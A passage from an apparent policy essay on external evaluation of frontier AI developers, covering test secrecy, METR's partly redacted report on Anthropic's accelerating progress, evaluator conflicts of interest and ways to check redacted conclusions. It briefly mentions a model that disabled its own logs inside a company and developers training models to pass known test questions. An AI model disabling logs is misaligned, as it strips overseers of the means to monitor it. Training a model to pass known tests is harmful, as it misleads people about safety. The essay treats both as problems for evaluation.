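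Evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that learns their exact test questions could train a model to pass them without making it any safer. Embedding an evaluator may increase this risk when it runs its tests on the developer's equipment, as Transluce will. A good contract would therefore also restrict what OpenAI may do with Transluce's tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both developers and evaluators.

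### When a redacted conclusion deserves belief

The published evidence alone, METR's benchmark analysis, gives good support for the claim that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, since even the lowest estimate of the speedup factor is above one. Its support for a factor of two is weaker, because other reasonable assumptions lead to quite different figures. The claim that no obvious bottleneck will stop the acceleration depends much more on trust, because Anthropic withheld the details. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, but notes that it may not apply to complex work without clear answers.

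Redactions can bias a report even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator see ten experiments, six of which suggest that its model is dangerous. If the developer redacts five of those six as trade secrets, the published evidence will look reassuring. The evaluator can avoid misleading readers by keeping its original conclusion and explaining that the redacted evidence was less favourable. Saying only that evidence was redacted would help less, because readers would not know whether it was favourable.

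The redacted evidence in METR's report probably does not settle how strong the case for acceleration is, although Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the case is stronger than the public evidence suggests. METR relied on the redacted material, but it also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to combine it. A different evaluator might have read the same material and chosen a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

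Evaluators need to disclose especially fully how they searched when they claim that something did not happen. An evaluator needs only one reliable record to show that Larkfield's model once disabled its logs inside the company, but showing that the model never did so requires records from every place where it could have happened, and monitors that would have detected it. An assessor that finds no subversion at OpenAI should therefore publish which models, dates and systems it covered, even if OpenAI redacts everything else. This information seldom helps competitors, and without it readers cannot tell whether the assessor found nothing because the model is safe or because the search was narrow.

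An evaluator's past conduct is also relevant. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, takes no payment for its assessments and contradicted the impression given by the August report. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the finding. However, METR depends on companies for access and free use of their models. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is a reasonable safeguard when few people have the necessary expertise.

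A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would add more than further assurances from the first. OpenAI's board committee can do this for Transluce's report, but it belongs to the organisation under review. Another independent evaluator could repeat METR's analysis under the same confidentiality terms. The EU's AI Office could also use its power to request unpublished information. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR report. Legislators would have to keep the report's secrets confidential, but they could still check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

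Contracts could also limit how long redactions last. An estimate of algorithmic progress that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use two years later, once other companies have found the same improvements. If Anthropic and METR agreed to review the redactions each year, outsiders could eventually check whether METR had judged the evidence well. This would help them decide how far to trust METR's next redacted report, although it would come too late to influence decisions about the models METR had studied.
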